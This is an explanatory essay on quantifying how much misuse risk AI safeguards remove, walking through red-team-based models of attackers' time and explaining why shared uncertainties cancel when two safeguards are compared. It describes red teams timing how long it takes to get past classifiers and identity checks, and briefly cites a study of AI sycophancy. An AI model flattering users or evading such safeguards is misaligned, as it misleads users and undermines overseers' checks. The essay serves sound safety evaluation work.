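# Why comparing two AI safeguards can be more certain than estimating what either one achieves

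## How the risk removed by an AI safeguard is estimated

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes harmful use of an AI system rarer, harder or less damaging. AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate models that read each request and each answer and block the ones that look harmful. They ban the accounts of users who keep making harmful requests, and some check identities so that a banned user cannot easily return under another name. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes such safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a system.

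Every safeguard takes money and engineers' time and turns away some people with legitimate purposes, so a developer or a regulator has reason to ask how much harm it prevents. The *risk removed* by a safeguard is the expected yearly harm without it minus the expected yearly harm with it. Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills a million people counts as a thousand deaths a year. An *absolute estimate* is a figure for the risk removed by one safeguard, in deaths or dollars a year. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two safeguards removes more risk, or how many times more.

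Absolute estimates of the risk an AI safeguard removes are often uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred. Whether a comparison of two such estimates is even more uncertain depends on where the uncertainty enters the calculation.

Developers do not usually estimate how much risk a safeguard removes. Their safety policies typically require a set of safeguards once a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that developers who work this way cannot know how much the safeguards reduce risk, because nobody has measured the risk.

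### A model built on attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit method for misuse safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below some level. The one in this paper concerns an imaginary developer and a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means that such a person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The method assumes that harmful projects take a long time and that most people give up. An AI assistant saves the attacker time, and a safeguard reduces how much time it saves.

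The calculation starts from *a*, the number of attempts expected in a year, and *D*, the damage expected from each success. Attackers differ in persistence, so the next input is a distribution, f_T(t), which describes how common it is for an attacker to invest an amount of time t. The last is a success curve, p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t. The yearly risk is then

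R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

where the integral runs over all amounts of time from zero upward. It is only an average. One takes the chance of success at each amount of time, weights it by how many attackers invest that much, and adds up the results, which gives the chance that an attempt picked at random succeeds. Multiplying by *a* gives successes a year, and multiplying by *D* gives harm a year.

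Clymer and colleagues apply this formula to different situations, keeping *a*, *D* and f_T the same and changing only the success curve. The curve p_none describes attackers in a world where the developer has not released the assistant. The curve p_pre describes attackers who have the assistant without any safeguards, and p_post those who face it with safeguards in place. The corresponding risks are R_none, R_pre and R_post. (A reader who finds p_pre in the printed formula for R_none should take it for a slip. It would make R_none equal to R_pre, and a safeguarded assistant would then always come out as no more dangerous than no assistant at all.)

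The model estimates the *uplift*, R_post − R_none, which is the harm added by releasing the safeguarded assistant. A developer needs this figure to decide whether to release the assistant. The risk removed by the safeguards is instead R_pre − R_post, which is calculated from the same inputs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 20 attempts a year and each success does $500 million of damage. Sixty per cent of attackers stop after a month and have practically no chance in any scenario. Thirty per cent keep going for six months and ten per cent for two years. With an unprotected assistant, the six-month attackers succeed 1% of the time and the two-year attackers 6%. The average chance per attempt is 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%, or 0.9%, so R_pre is 20 × $500 million × 0.009 = $90 million a year. Safeguards lower the two chances to 0.4% and 3.8%, which makes the average 0.5% and R_post $50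 million. Without any assistant, the chances are 0.2% and 1.4%, and R_none is $20 million. The uplift (R_post − R_none) is therefore $30 million a year, and the risk removed (R_pre − R_post) is $40 million. If there were really 200 attempts a year, the risk removed would be $400 million, but tests of the assistant would give the same results.

### How testers' results shift the success curve

This method estimates the fall from 1% to 0.4% in the example from a timed test. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, people the developer pays to look for weaknesses, then tries to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil the requests. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer. The developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent for each tester.

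The developer handles account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time probing everything else. Instead of banning testers in the main test, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team tests only the identity checks, and its results set the size of the penalty. The developer then merges the individual curves and extrapolates them to get E(r), the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. Because testers differ, E(r) is a random variable.

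One more number connects this to the success curve: Q, the rate at which an attacker gets through requests when nothing stands in the way. Without safeguards, r requests take a time of r/Q. With them, the same requests take r/Q + E(r). Clymer and colleagues treat an attacker who has reached the same point in the work as having the same chance of success, however long it took to get there:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

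Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day to an unprotected assistant, so 60 requests take 30 days. If the red team's results imply that getting past the safeguards would add 20 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 50 instead of day 30. Repeating this for every number of requests, r, shifts the whole curve to the right. Attackers are as persistent as before, but more of them give up while their chance of success is still low.

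Taken literally, the equation is wrong for very strong safeguards, because a large enough E(r) pushes p_post below p_none. That would mean attackers do worse with the assistant than without it, even though they are free to ignore it. The calculation should therefore keep p_post from falling below p_none. Safeguards on the assistant can then remove at most R_pre − R_none, which is $70 million a year in the invented example.

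Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false", though they think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that they err toward overstating the risk. They assume that nobody succeeds in less than the two weeks that define an attempt. They also assume that the number of attempts a year is fixed and spread evenly over the year, that each attempt is independent of the others, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Finally, they assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. Independence is doubtful, since a person who finds a weakness can pass it on. The fixed number of attempts is perhaps even less plausible, because an assistant that is easy to misuse may tempt people who would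 otherwise never have tried.

### SaferAI's four factors

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, allows for that possibility. It breaks risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts each actor makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack. Multiplying the first two gives the *a* of the earlier model. The paper keeps them separate because AI can affect them differently, by giving more people a reason to attack and by letting each of them attack faster.

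In SaferAI's cyber report, Murray and colleagues estimated these factors for nine attack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They treated an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so they calculated its chance of success by multiplying the chance of each step, given that the earlier steps had succeeded. They based the estimates for attacks without AI on incident statistics, case studies and an expert reviewer. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked nine cybersecurity experts about one scenario and used language models in the role of experts for the rest. They asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. Each answer included a low value, a best guess and a high value. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. A computer simulation then repeatedly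 drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

The cyber report assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, with no safeguard in place, so its results correspond to R_pre and R_none. Estimating the risk removed would also require a set of values for attackers who face a protected system, and E(r) is an attempt to supply part of that set. The two structures correspond roughly as follows.

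| Input in Clymer and colleagues | Counterpart in Murray and colleagues | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, *a* | Number of actors × attempts per actor | Judgment about the world |
| Damage per success, *D* | Damage per successful attack | Judgment about the world |
| Time attackers invest, f_T | No separate factor | Judgment about the world |
| Success curve without the assistant, p_none | Baseline chance of success | Judgment, with past cases where they exist |
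| Success curve with the unprotected assistant, p_pre, and request rate, Q | Chance of success with AI | Judgment, informed by tests of the AI's abilities |
| Time to get past the safeguards, E(r) | None | Tests of the safeguard |

### Why the judgments about the world are so uncertain

Only the last row depends mainly on tests of the safeguard, and even there the evidence is weaker in practice than it could be in principle. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the same three factors (attempts, chance of success and harm) by a fourth for how freely the developer gives out access. On their central figures for cyberattacks, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service offers to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They present this as a target for auditors and do not suggest that any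 existing access scheme meets it. Their evidence is thinnest on how well such restrictions work, because outsiders would need the developer's own records of, for example, how often its identity checks let the wrong people through. But the developer controls the system and can find this out by running more tests.

A developer cannot do the same for the other rows. People who plan attacks do not publish their numbers, budgets or failures, and many victims keep quiet. Even for cybercrime, which is common, *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) found earlier estimates of the yearly cost that ran from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% range (an interval judged 90% likely to contain the true value) of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate relies mainly on surveys of victims, to get around under-reporting.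 The paper also concludes that the data are too poor to show directly whether AI has modestly raised the total, so even hindsight would do little to correct a bad forecast.

The risk from biological attacks is hard to estimate because there have been so few. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, or about 0.7 a year. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 events from 1990 to 2020, or about four a year. The two datasets cover different periods and use different definitions, so even the historical rate varies sixfold depending on which one is used. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Most of these incidents killed nobody. In one catalogue of 42 bioterrorism incidents that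 the article draws on, only the anthrax letters of 2001 caused deaths, five in all. Such records therefore show almost nothing about *D* for an attack that starts an epidemic.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from lone attackers who set off an epidemic. In his model, such an epidemic kills between 100,000 and 10 million people. He puts the present risk, before any help from more capable AI, at 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000, a spread of about 240 times. He writes that any single assessment of this kind relies heavily on subjective judgment. Anterola and colleagues declined to derive a biological threshold because they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

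The people who build these models acknowledge that they are uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but maintain that an uncertain model is usually better than none. SaferAI's cyber report does not yet recommend "making use of the exact numbers for decision-making", and presents its results as illustrations rather than forecasts. Anterola and colleagues describe all their cyber inputs as "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting guesses.

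A developer choosing between a stricter classifier and a tighter identity check could use a model of this kind to estimate how much risk each would remove. Each estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and much of the error in both would come from the same guesses about how many people will try and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Can the developer still tell which safeguard removes more risk?

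## How shared factors cancel in differences and ratios

A developer can often be more certain about how two safeguards compare than about what either one achieves. The reason is easier to see with car prices than with attacks. Suppose a buyer in Europe is choosing between two American cars. The first costs $40,000 and the second $44,000, each give or take $1,000. The buyer will pay next month and thinks a dollar could then cost anything from 0.80 to 1.20 euros. The first car will therefore cost between €31,200 and €49,200, and the second between €34,400 and €54,000.

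The first car is certainly cheaper, although the two euro ranges alone don't show it. Its highest dollar price, $41,000, is below the second car's lowest, $43,000, and the same exchange rate will apply to both. The euro ranges overlap only because they allow a strong dollar for the first car and a weak dollar for the second, which can't both happen at once.

The exchange rate does affect how much the buyer saves in euros. The saving of $2,000 to $6,000 could be anything from €1,600 to €7,200. But the second car costs 5% to 15% more in either currency.

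The same problem comes up in life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. If two factories draw on the same power plant, an error in estimating the plant's emissions shifts the totals for both products in the same direction. In *Quantified uncertainties in comparative Life Cycle Assessment*, Mendoza Beltran, Prado and colleagues (2018) examined statistical methods for comparing products and concluded that ignoring shared uncertainties can lead to incorrect recommendations.

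### Shared multipliers

A *shared factor* is an uncertain quantity that has the same value under both options, like the exchange rate. The number of attempts at misuse is a shared factor if neither safeguard changes it. A *safeguard-specific factor* differs between the options, like the dollar prices of the cars.

Let K, the *risk scale*, be the expected yearly harm with no safeguard: attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Let e, the *share removed*, be the fraction of K that a safeguard eliminates. Safeguard A then removes K × e_A and safeguard B removes K × e_B. Their ratio and their difference are

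(K × e_A) / (K × e_B) = e_A / e_B

K × e_A − K × e_B = K × (e_A − e_B)

K cancels in the ratio. If A removes 60% of the risk and B removes 30%, A removes twice as much whether K is a thousand dollars or a trillion. In the difference, K remains as a multiplier, but since K is positive, the difference is positive whenever e_A is larger than e_B. A mistake about K can make A's advantage look too big or too small, but it cannot make B look better. We can therefore find out which safeguard removes more risk without knowing K or even having a probability distribution for it.

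In the model by Clymer and colleagues, K is R_pre, the yearly risk from the assistant without safeguards. Attempts (*a*) and damage (*D*) multiply every risk in that model, so they cancel in the share removed:

e = (R_pre − R_post) / R_pre = 1 − ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt / ∫ p_pre(t) f_T(t) dt

In the earlier invented example, the safeguards removed $40 million of a $90 million risk, or 44%, and that share would be the same with ten times as many attempts. The distribution of attackers' persistence, f_T, also appears in both integrals, but it does not cancel, because it determines how much each part of a success curve counts, and two safeguards may lower different parts.

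Logarithms also show the cancellation, because they turn multiplication into addition. K becomes an added log K, which disappears when we subtract one estimate's logarithm from the other's. Murray and colleagues use this method to divide an increase in cyber risk among their four factors. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, but leaves the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack unchanged. Risk then rises sixfold. Since log 6 = log 2 + log 3, the method attributes 39% of the increase to the number of attackers and 61% to their chance of success. The two unchanged factors each contribute log 1, which is zero, however uncertain their values are.

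### Shared added terms

Some harm, H, will happen whichever safeguard the developer picks, because some attackers use another company's model or no AI at all. Total harm is H + K × (1 − e_A) with safeguard A and H + K × (1 − e_B) with safeguard B. Subtracting the first total from the second cancels H and leaves K × (e_A − e_B), as before, but H remains in the ratio of the two totals.

Suppose K is $100 million, so that A leaves $40 million of harm and B leaves $70 million. If H is zero, total harm is 43% lower with A than with B. If H is $300 million, the totals are $340 million and $370 million, so A's is only 8% lower. If H is $3 billion, A's is 1% lower. In all three cases, A prevents $30 million more harm than B. The ratio of the risks removed also stays at 2 to 1, because each risk removed is the difference between two totals that both include H, so H cancels before the division.

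| Shared quantity | Which safeguard is ahead | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, such as K | No effect | Drops out | Changes its size in proportion |
| Added term, such as harm neither safeguard touches | No effect | Drops out of the ratio of risks removed, but moves the ratio of remaining risks towards 1 | Drops out |

The uplift in Clymer and colleagues' model, R_post − R_none, subtracts a shared term, so the ratio of two uplifts can depend heavily on R_none even though their difference does not. Suppose the safeguards in the earlier example leave R_post at $50 million and a stricter set would leave it at $35 million. If R_none is $20 million, the uplifts are $30 million and $15 million, a ratio of two. If R_none is $30 million, they are $20 million and $5 million, a ratio of four. At $34 million, the ratio is sixteen. The stricter set is better by $15 million in each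 case.

Both difficulties appear in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a study of sycophancy in AI models. It measured an effect as the difference between average results in two conditions, then calculated how much various interventions reduced it, first using the effect itself and then after subtracting a comparison effect. The comparison figure was the same with and without the intervention, so it cancels in the absolute reduction but changes the percentage reduction. For an intervention called conflict disclosure, the percentage reduction was 33% in the first calculation (90% interval roughly −20% to 66%) and 75% in the second (roughly −90% to 256%). The paper treats the absolute reductions as the more stable summary, since a ratio can become extremely uncertain when its denominator approaches zero.

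The ratio between two safeguards' effects is also poorly known when one of them does almost nothing. If A removes 60% of the risk and B removes between 1% and 5%, A is between 12 and 60 times as effective. But A is obviously better, and the difference between them is known quite precisely, at 55 to 59 percentage points.

### A worked example

Suppose the number of attempts a year has a median of 10 and a 90% range of 1 to 100. One attempt in a hundred succeeds. The harm per success has a median of $1 billion and a 90% range of $0.1 billion to $10 billion. Attempts and harm are independent, and both are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

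The median of K is 10 × 1% × $1 billion, or $100 million a year. Its 90% range is wider than that of either input, but extends less than a hundredfold in each direction, because attempts and harm would both have to be extreme at once to reach that far. On a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the independent uncertainties. Each input's range extends by a factor of 10 on either side of its median, so K's range extends by a factor of 10^√2, or about 26, from about $3.9 million to $2.6 billion.

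Safeguard A removes 60% of K, with a 90% range of 50% to 70%. Safeguard B removes 30%, with a range of 20% to 40%. The absolute estimates are then:

- for A, a median of $60 million a year and a range of about $2.3 million to $1.6 billion
- for B, a median of $30 million a year and a range of about $1.1 million to $0.8 billion

The ranges overlap almost entirely, and nearly all their width comes from uncertainty about K. If the developer ran more tests and learned both shares exactly, neither range would shrink noticeably, but if it somehow learned that K was exactly $100 million, A's range would shrink to between $50 million and $70 million.

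Holding the shares at 60% and 30% and changing only K gives the following figures.

| K, per year | A removes | B removes | Ratio | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.9 million | $2.34 million | $1.17 million | 2 | $1.17 million |
| $100 million | $60 million | $30 million | 2 | $30 million |
| $2.6 billion | $1.56 billion | $0.78 billion | 2 | $0.78 billion |

B can look better than A only if we compare A's figure in one row with B's figure in a row further down. That comparison assumes there would be fewer attackers, or milder attacks, if the developer chose A than if it chose B. A simulation that uses the same value of K for both safeguards in each run excludes such pairs, and can then estimate the probability that A is better.

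The ratio is only approximately 2, because the shares are uncertain too. If the errors in the two shares are independent, the ratio's 90% range is about 1.4 to 3.1, far narrower than the range for either safeguard alone, which spans a factor of nearly 700. More red-team testing would narrow it further, because those tests give direct evidence about the shares. The difference between A and B, however, is as uncertain as K. Its median is about $30 million, but it could plausibly be $1 million or $800 million. If A costs $20 million a year more than B, its extra benefit may therefore not cover its extra cost.

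The comparison also stays the same if one uses averages instead of medians. The mean of K is about $710 million, seven times its median, because a small chance of very large losses pulls it up. Measured by the mean, A removes $426 million a year and B removes $213 million. Two analysts could therefore disagree sevenfold about what either safeguard achieves, merely because one reported medians and the other means, and still agree that A removes twice as much. (For the means, this requires that the shares do not themselves depend on K.)

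### Cancellation in published estimates

Countries have long had to deal with shared errors when reporting their greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC's *Good Practice Guidance and Uncertainty Management in National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, from the United Nations' climate science panel, puts the uncertainty in a developed country's emissions for a single year at around 20%. Citing preliminary evidence, it suggests that the uncertainty in the year-to-year trend could be only a few percent in industrialised countries. A method that overestimates a source of emissions one year will probably overestimate it the next. If emissions fall from 100 to 90 million tonnes and the method overestimates both figures by 20%, the inventory will record a fall from 120 to 108 million tonnes. The recorded percentage fall of 10% is correct, although the recorded fall of 12 million tonnes is too large.

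Righetti's model of lone attackers who start an epidemic is also a product of factors. He compares two levels of AI ability rather than two safeguards, but the algebra is the same. His baseline is 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. He estimates 14,000 deaths a year, with a range of about 1,200 to 305,000, if AI systems could coach people with little experience through the practical work and the planning, and developers took no further precautions. The two ranges overlap from about 1,200 to 35,000.

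He uses the same values in both cases for the chance that a release grows into an epidemic (10% to 40%) and the number of deaths if it does (100,000 to 10 million). These two factors account for much of the width of both ranges, but they have no effect on the ratio. Expected deaths rise sevenfold, and so does the yearly chance of an epidemic, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

The sevenfold increase is still uncertain, because it depends on the factors that do change. In Righetti's estimate, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Risk rises only sevenfold because most of the additional people belong to groups whose members are much less likely to try. Checking the sevenfold figure therefore requires evidence about who gains the ability and how many of them would use it. Better data on how deadly epidemics are would not make the figure more certain.

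Reporting one risk as a multiple of another does not by itself cancel the uncertainty they share. Murray and colleagues present the risk with AI as a multiple of the risk without it. For the error bars, they divide the middle half of the distribution of risk with AI by the *mean* risk without AI. Because the mean is a single number, dividing by it only rescales the bars, which still include any uncertainty the two risks have in common.

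Dividing the first car's euro range by the second car's average price of €44,000 gives 0.71 to 1.12, which wrongly implies that the first car could cost 12% more than the second. To cancel the exchange rate, one has to divide each possible price of the first car by the second car's price *at the same rate*.

### The two premises

A shared factor cancels only if it has the same value under both options and enters both calculations in the same way.

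The first premise would fail for the cars if the buyer had to pay for one today and the other next month, because the exchange rate could change in between. For safeguards, a factor such as the number of attempts must actually be the same under both options. An analyst may enter 10 attempts a year for both, but if strict identity checks would discourage some people from trying and a classifier would not, the true numbers differ and do not cancel. Clymer and colleagues ensure that the premise holds by assuming a fixed number of attempts. Righetti does not assume this, and for two of his three groups he doubles the share of capable people who try each year, reasoning that more people might try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances.

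The second premise would fail if the dealer selling the first car added a fixed fee of €4,000. The exchange rate would still be the same for both cars, but it would multiply the whole price of the second car and only part of the price of the first. If the cars were priced at $40,000 and $44,000, the first would be cheaper if a dollar were worth more than one euro and more expensive if it were worth less, so the ranking would depend on the exchange rate even though both cars share it. The same can happen with safeguards that work against different kinds of attack. Each kind has its own K, so an error in one K changes the two estimates by different proportions.

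Checking both premises doesn't require estimating K. The first depends on how attackers and victims would respond to each safeguard, and the second on where the factor appears in the formula. We can also check each factor separately. Two safeguards may lead to different numbers of attempts but the same harm per success, in which case the harm per success cancels even though the number of attempts does not.

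## Why overlapping ranges do not mean a doubtful ranking

The dollar ranges for safeguards A and B in the worked example overlap, but the overlap alone does not make the ranking doubtful, because each range describes only one estimate. Whether A is ahead depends on the difference between the two estimates, and how uncertain that difference is depends on whether the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction.

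### The variance of a difference

The variance of an uncertain quantity is the average squared distance from its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which gives a typical size for the error. For two uncertain quantities X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The variance of the difference between X and Y is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be above their means together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. It equals the product of their standard deviations and their correlation, a number between −1 and 1.

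Suppose two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100.

| Correlation between the errors | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 300 | 17.3 |
| 0 | 200 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1.4 |

The ranges of the two forecasts are the same in every row. If the errors are unrelated, the difference between the forecasts is more uncertain than either forecast, which may be why people expect a comparison of two bad estimates to be worse than the estimates themselves. Here the difference is less uncertain than either forecast only when the correlation between their errors exceeds 0.5.

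Environmental modellers met the same problem when they advised on policy. The uncertainty in their predictions is often much larger than the expected difference between policies, so no policy seems to have a noticeable effect. Yet it is sometimes obvious that a policy would at least help. Reichert and Borsuk (2005), in *Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?*, resolved this by analysing how the outcomes under different policies depend on each other. They concluded that the difference between two predictions can be much less uncertain than either prediction, and that decision-makers may need to know the uncertainty of the difference as well as the usual figures.

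They illustrated the argument with a simple model of a lake and several ways of reducing the phosphorus discharged into it. To use invented figures, suppose rain washes somewhere between 20 and 80 tonnes of phosphorus a year off the surrounding farmland. A sewage works adds another 10 tonnes, and a filter would remove 6 to 8 of them. The lake then receives 30 to 90 tonnes without the filter and 22 to 84 tonnes with it. These ranges overlap almost entirely, but the filter lowers the load by 6 to 8 tonnes however much the farmland contributes.

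In the lake comparison, the shared uncertainty is added to both estimates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The risk scale K multiplies both estimates, so the variance formula needs more care. With the wide distribution in the worked example, K has a mean of about $710 million and a standard deviation of about $5 billion. If A removes 60% of K and B removes 30%, A's lead is 0.3 × K, with a mean of $213 million and a standard deviation of $1.5 billion. B cannot be better, because 0.3 × K is always positive, but an analyst who assumed that the lead followed a bell curve would give B a 44% chance of being better. The standard deviation is large only because K might be enormous, and in those cases A is further ahead.

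Taking logarithms first avoids this problem. Log K is then added to both estimates, like the phosphorus from the farmland, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the errors in the two shares are independent, the variance of the difference is the variance of log e_A plus that of log e_B.

### Joint and separate sampling

Analysts seldom work out covariances by hand. They usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. With *joint sampling*, each run has three steps:

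1. Draw one value of K.
2. Draw a share removed for A and a share removed for B.
3. Multiply both shares by the same K and record which safeguard removes more.

*Separate sampling* changes the first step by drawing one K for A and another for B. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever two teams simulate one safeguard each and a third person compares their results, or when an analyst saves only the final distributions and later draws from them.

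Both procedures produce the same range for A and the same range for B, so a reader cannot tell from the ranges which procedure an analyst used. But the procedures can lead to very different conclusions about the ranking. With the shares held at 60% and 30%, joint sampling puts A ahead in every run, while separate sampling puts B ahead whenever its K is more than twice A's.

How often that happens follows from the spread of K. Its 90% range extends by a factor of about 26 on either side of the median, which is 1.41 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Since a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, the standard deviation of log K is 1.41 / 1.645, or 0.86. The difference between two independent draws of log K has a standard deviation √2 times as large. A's advantage of a factor of two is log10 2, or 0.30, on the same scale. Dividing one by the other gives

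log10 2 / (√2 × 0.86) = 0.30 / 1.22 ≈ 0.25

About 60% of a bell curve's area lies below the point 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, so A comes out ahead in only about 60% of runs when the two safeguards are sampled separately. If the shares also vary within the ranges given earlier, A loses about one in 4,000 joint runs and still wins about 60% of separately sampled ones.

More runs would not raise that figure, because separate sampling keeps comparing A in one possible world with B in another.

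A comparison of cars by Mendoza Beltran and colleagues shows that the overlap between two ranges reveals little about their ranking. They simulated the lifetime environmental effects of three types of car in 1,000 joint runs. For each pair, they calculated how far the two distributions overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and counted how often each car did better.

| Cars and effect compared | Overlap | Runs in which the first car did better |
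|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and combustion engine, ionising radiation | 0.79 | 100% |
| Hydrogen and battery, smog formation | 0.63 | 83% |
| Battery and combustion engine, acidification | 0.88 | 54% |

The distributions overlap more in the first row than in the second, yet the first row's ranking is more certain. The first and third rows have similar overlaps, but the ranking is unanimous in the first and close to a coin toss in the third.

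### What happened when product studies ignored shared inputs

Life cycle assessment is useful for studying the practical consequences because its analysts have used both procedures for years. In *Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts*, Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues (2015) listed earlier studies that took uncertainty into account. Of 15 comparative analyses in their list, eight used separate sampling, six used joint sampling, and the researchers could not tell which method the other one used.

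In their own study, Henriksson and colleagues asked whether catfish from large corporate farms in Vietnam caused lower greenhouse gas emissions than catfish from small family farms. They collected data from 36 farms of each type and ran 1,000 joint simulations. In each run, they gave both types of farm the same values for the emissions of shared suppliers, such as power and transport, and for the warming effect of each gas. They used separate values for pond emissions, since the two types of farm do not share ponds. The resulting ranges for both types were wide. But when they subtracted one result from the other within each run, the large farms' emissions were lower by a median of 824 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of fish.

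This study did not repeat the calculation with separate sampling, so it cannot show how often the choice of procedure changes a conclusion. A dispute over a way to save computing time led to a direct test. Qin and Suh had published ready-made uncertainty distributions for the products in ecoinvent, a large database of industrial processes, because 1,000 full simulations of the database took about a day on a personal computer. Heijungs, Henriksson and Guinée (2017) objected in a letter to the journal, *Pre-calculated LCI systems with uncertainties cannot be used in comparative LCA*. (LCA is life cycle assessment, and an LCI, or life cycle inventory, lists a product's emissions and use of resources.) Drawing two products from two ready-made distributions means sampling them separately. If the same power plant supplies both, its emissions may be high for one product and low for the other in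 the same run.

Qin and Suh (2018), in *Does the use of pre-calculated uncertainty values change the conclusions*, tested how much this mattered. They picked 10,000 random pairs of processes, compared one emission or resource for each pair, and simulated every comparison 1,000 times with each method. They counted one process as better if it had the lower value in at least 90% of the runs, and otherwise called the comparison inconclusive. The two methods led to the same conclusion for 94.7% of the pairs. For the other 5.3%, the comparison was conclusive with one method and inconclusive with the other. In a second set of 10,000 pairs of electricity-generating processes, this happened for 10.5%. The methods never gave opposite rankings in either set.

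The absence of reversals is reassuring but expected, because separate sampling mainly spreads out the difference between two options without moving its centre. This pulls the share of wins towards 50% but rarely past it, so a clear ranking usually ends up looking doubtful rather than reversed. Even in the safeguard example, where the effect is large, A still wins 60% of the time.

How often that happens depends on how much of their uncertainty the options share. Qin and Suh attribute the higher rate among electricity processes to the larger number of suppliers those processes share. Two safeguards for the same AI assistant probably share much more of their uncertainty. They face the same attackers and possible harms, and uncertainty about K is far larger than uncertainty about the safeguards. The rates of 5.3% and 10.5% are therefore a poor guide to comparisons of safeguards. Under Qin and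 Suh's rule, the 60% in the example would be inconclusive, even though A is better for every value of K.

Qin and Suh also consider two slightly different designs of one product. They advise leaving out the direct inputs that both designs share, which has the same effect as joint sampling. For two safeguards, the equivalent is to compare e_A with e_B directly.

### Why more simulated runs are not more evidence

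Henriksson and colleagues also applied a significance test to their 1,000 runs and got a p-value below 0.001, which researchers would normally treat as strong evidence. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work.

von Brömssen and Röös (2020), in *Why statistical testing and confidence intervals should not be used*, argue that this use of significance tests is fundamentally wrong. A researcher who measures another farm learns something new about farms. An analyst who simulates another run learns nothing new about them, because the run only works out what the chosen formula and input ranges already imply. But p-values shrink as the number of runs grows, and the analyst decides how many runs to make. Almost any difference becomes significant if the computer runs for long enough.

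If A and B are sampled separately, A might win 12 of 20 runs, and a test of whether it wins more or less than half the time would give a p-value of about 0.5. In 10,000 runs, A would win about 6,000 times, and the p-value would be far below one in a billion. The developer would know no more about the safeguards than before, and A's estimated chance of being ahead would still be 60%. The same problem arose with acidification in the study of cars. After 1,000 runs, a standard test showed a significant difference between the battery car and the combustion car, with a p-value below 0.0001, even though each had done better in about half the runs.

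Von Brömssen and Röös recommend reporting how often each option performs better. More runs make that proportion more stable but do not push it towards 0% or 100%. In their example, product B had higher emissions than product A in 1,675 of 2,000 runs when the inputs were sampled separately. When they gave one common input the same value for both products in each run, B was higher in 1,975. The 824 kg in the catfish study still fairly describes the model's result, but its p-value adds no useful information.

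Qin and Suh also warn against giving two options the same value for inputs they do not share, because this would make the difference look much more certain than it is. For instance, a database may use an average of many power plants to represent one plant, while the two products actually get their electricity from different plants. Qin and Suh accept that separate draws can then be more realistic. An analyst comparing safeguards must have a reason to think that K is the same under both before using joint sampling, since the mistake will not be visible in the simulation's results.

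### Common random numbers

The value of K is unknown. Many simulations also contain chance events, such as whether one simulated person infects another, so two runs with identical inputs give different results. This noise can hide a small effect. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but takes computing time. A method that needs less computing is to use *common random numbers*, so that the same chance events occur under both options.

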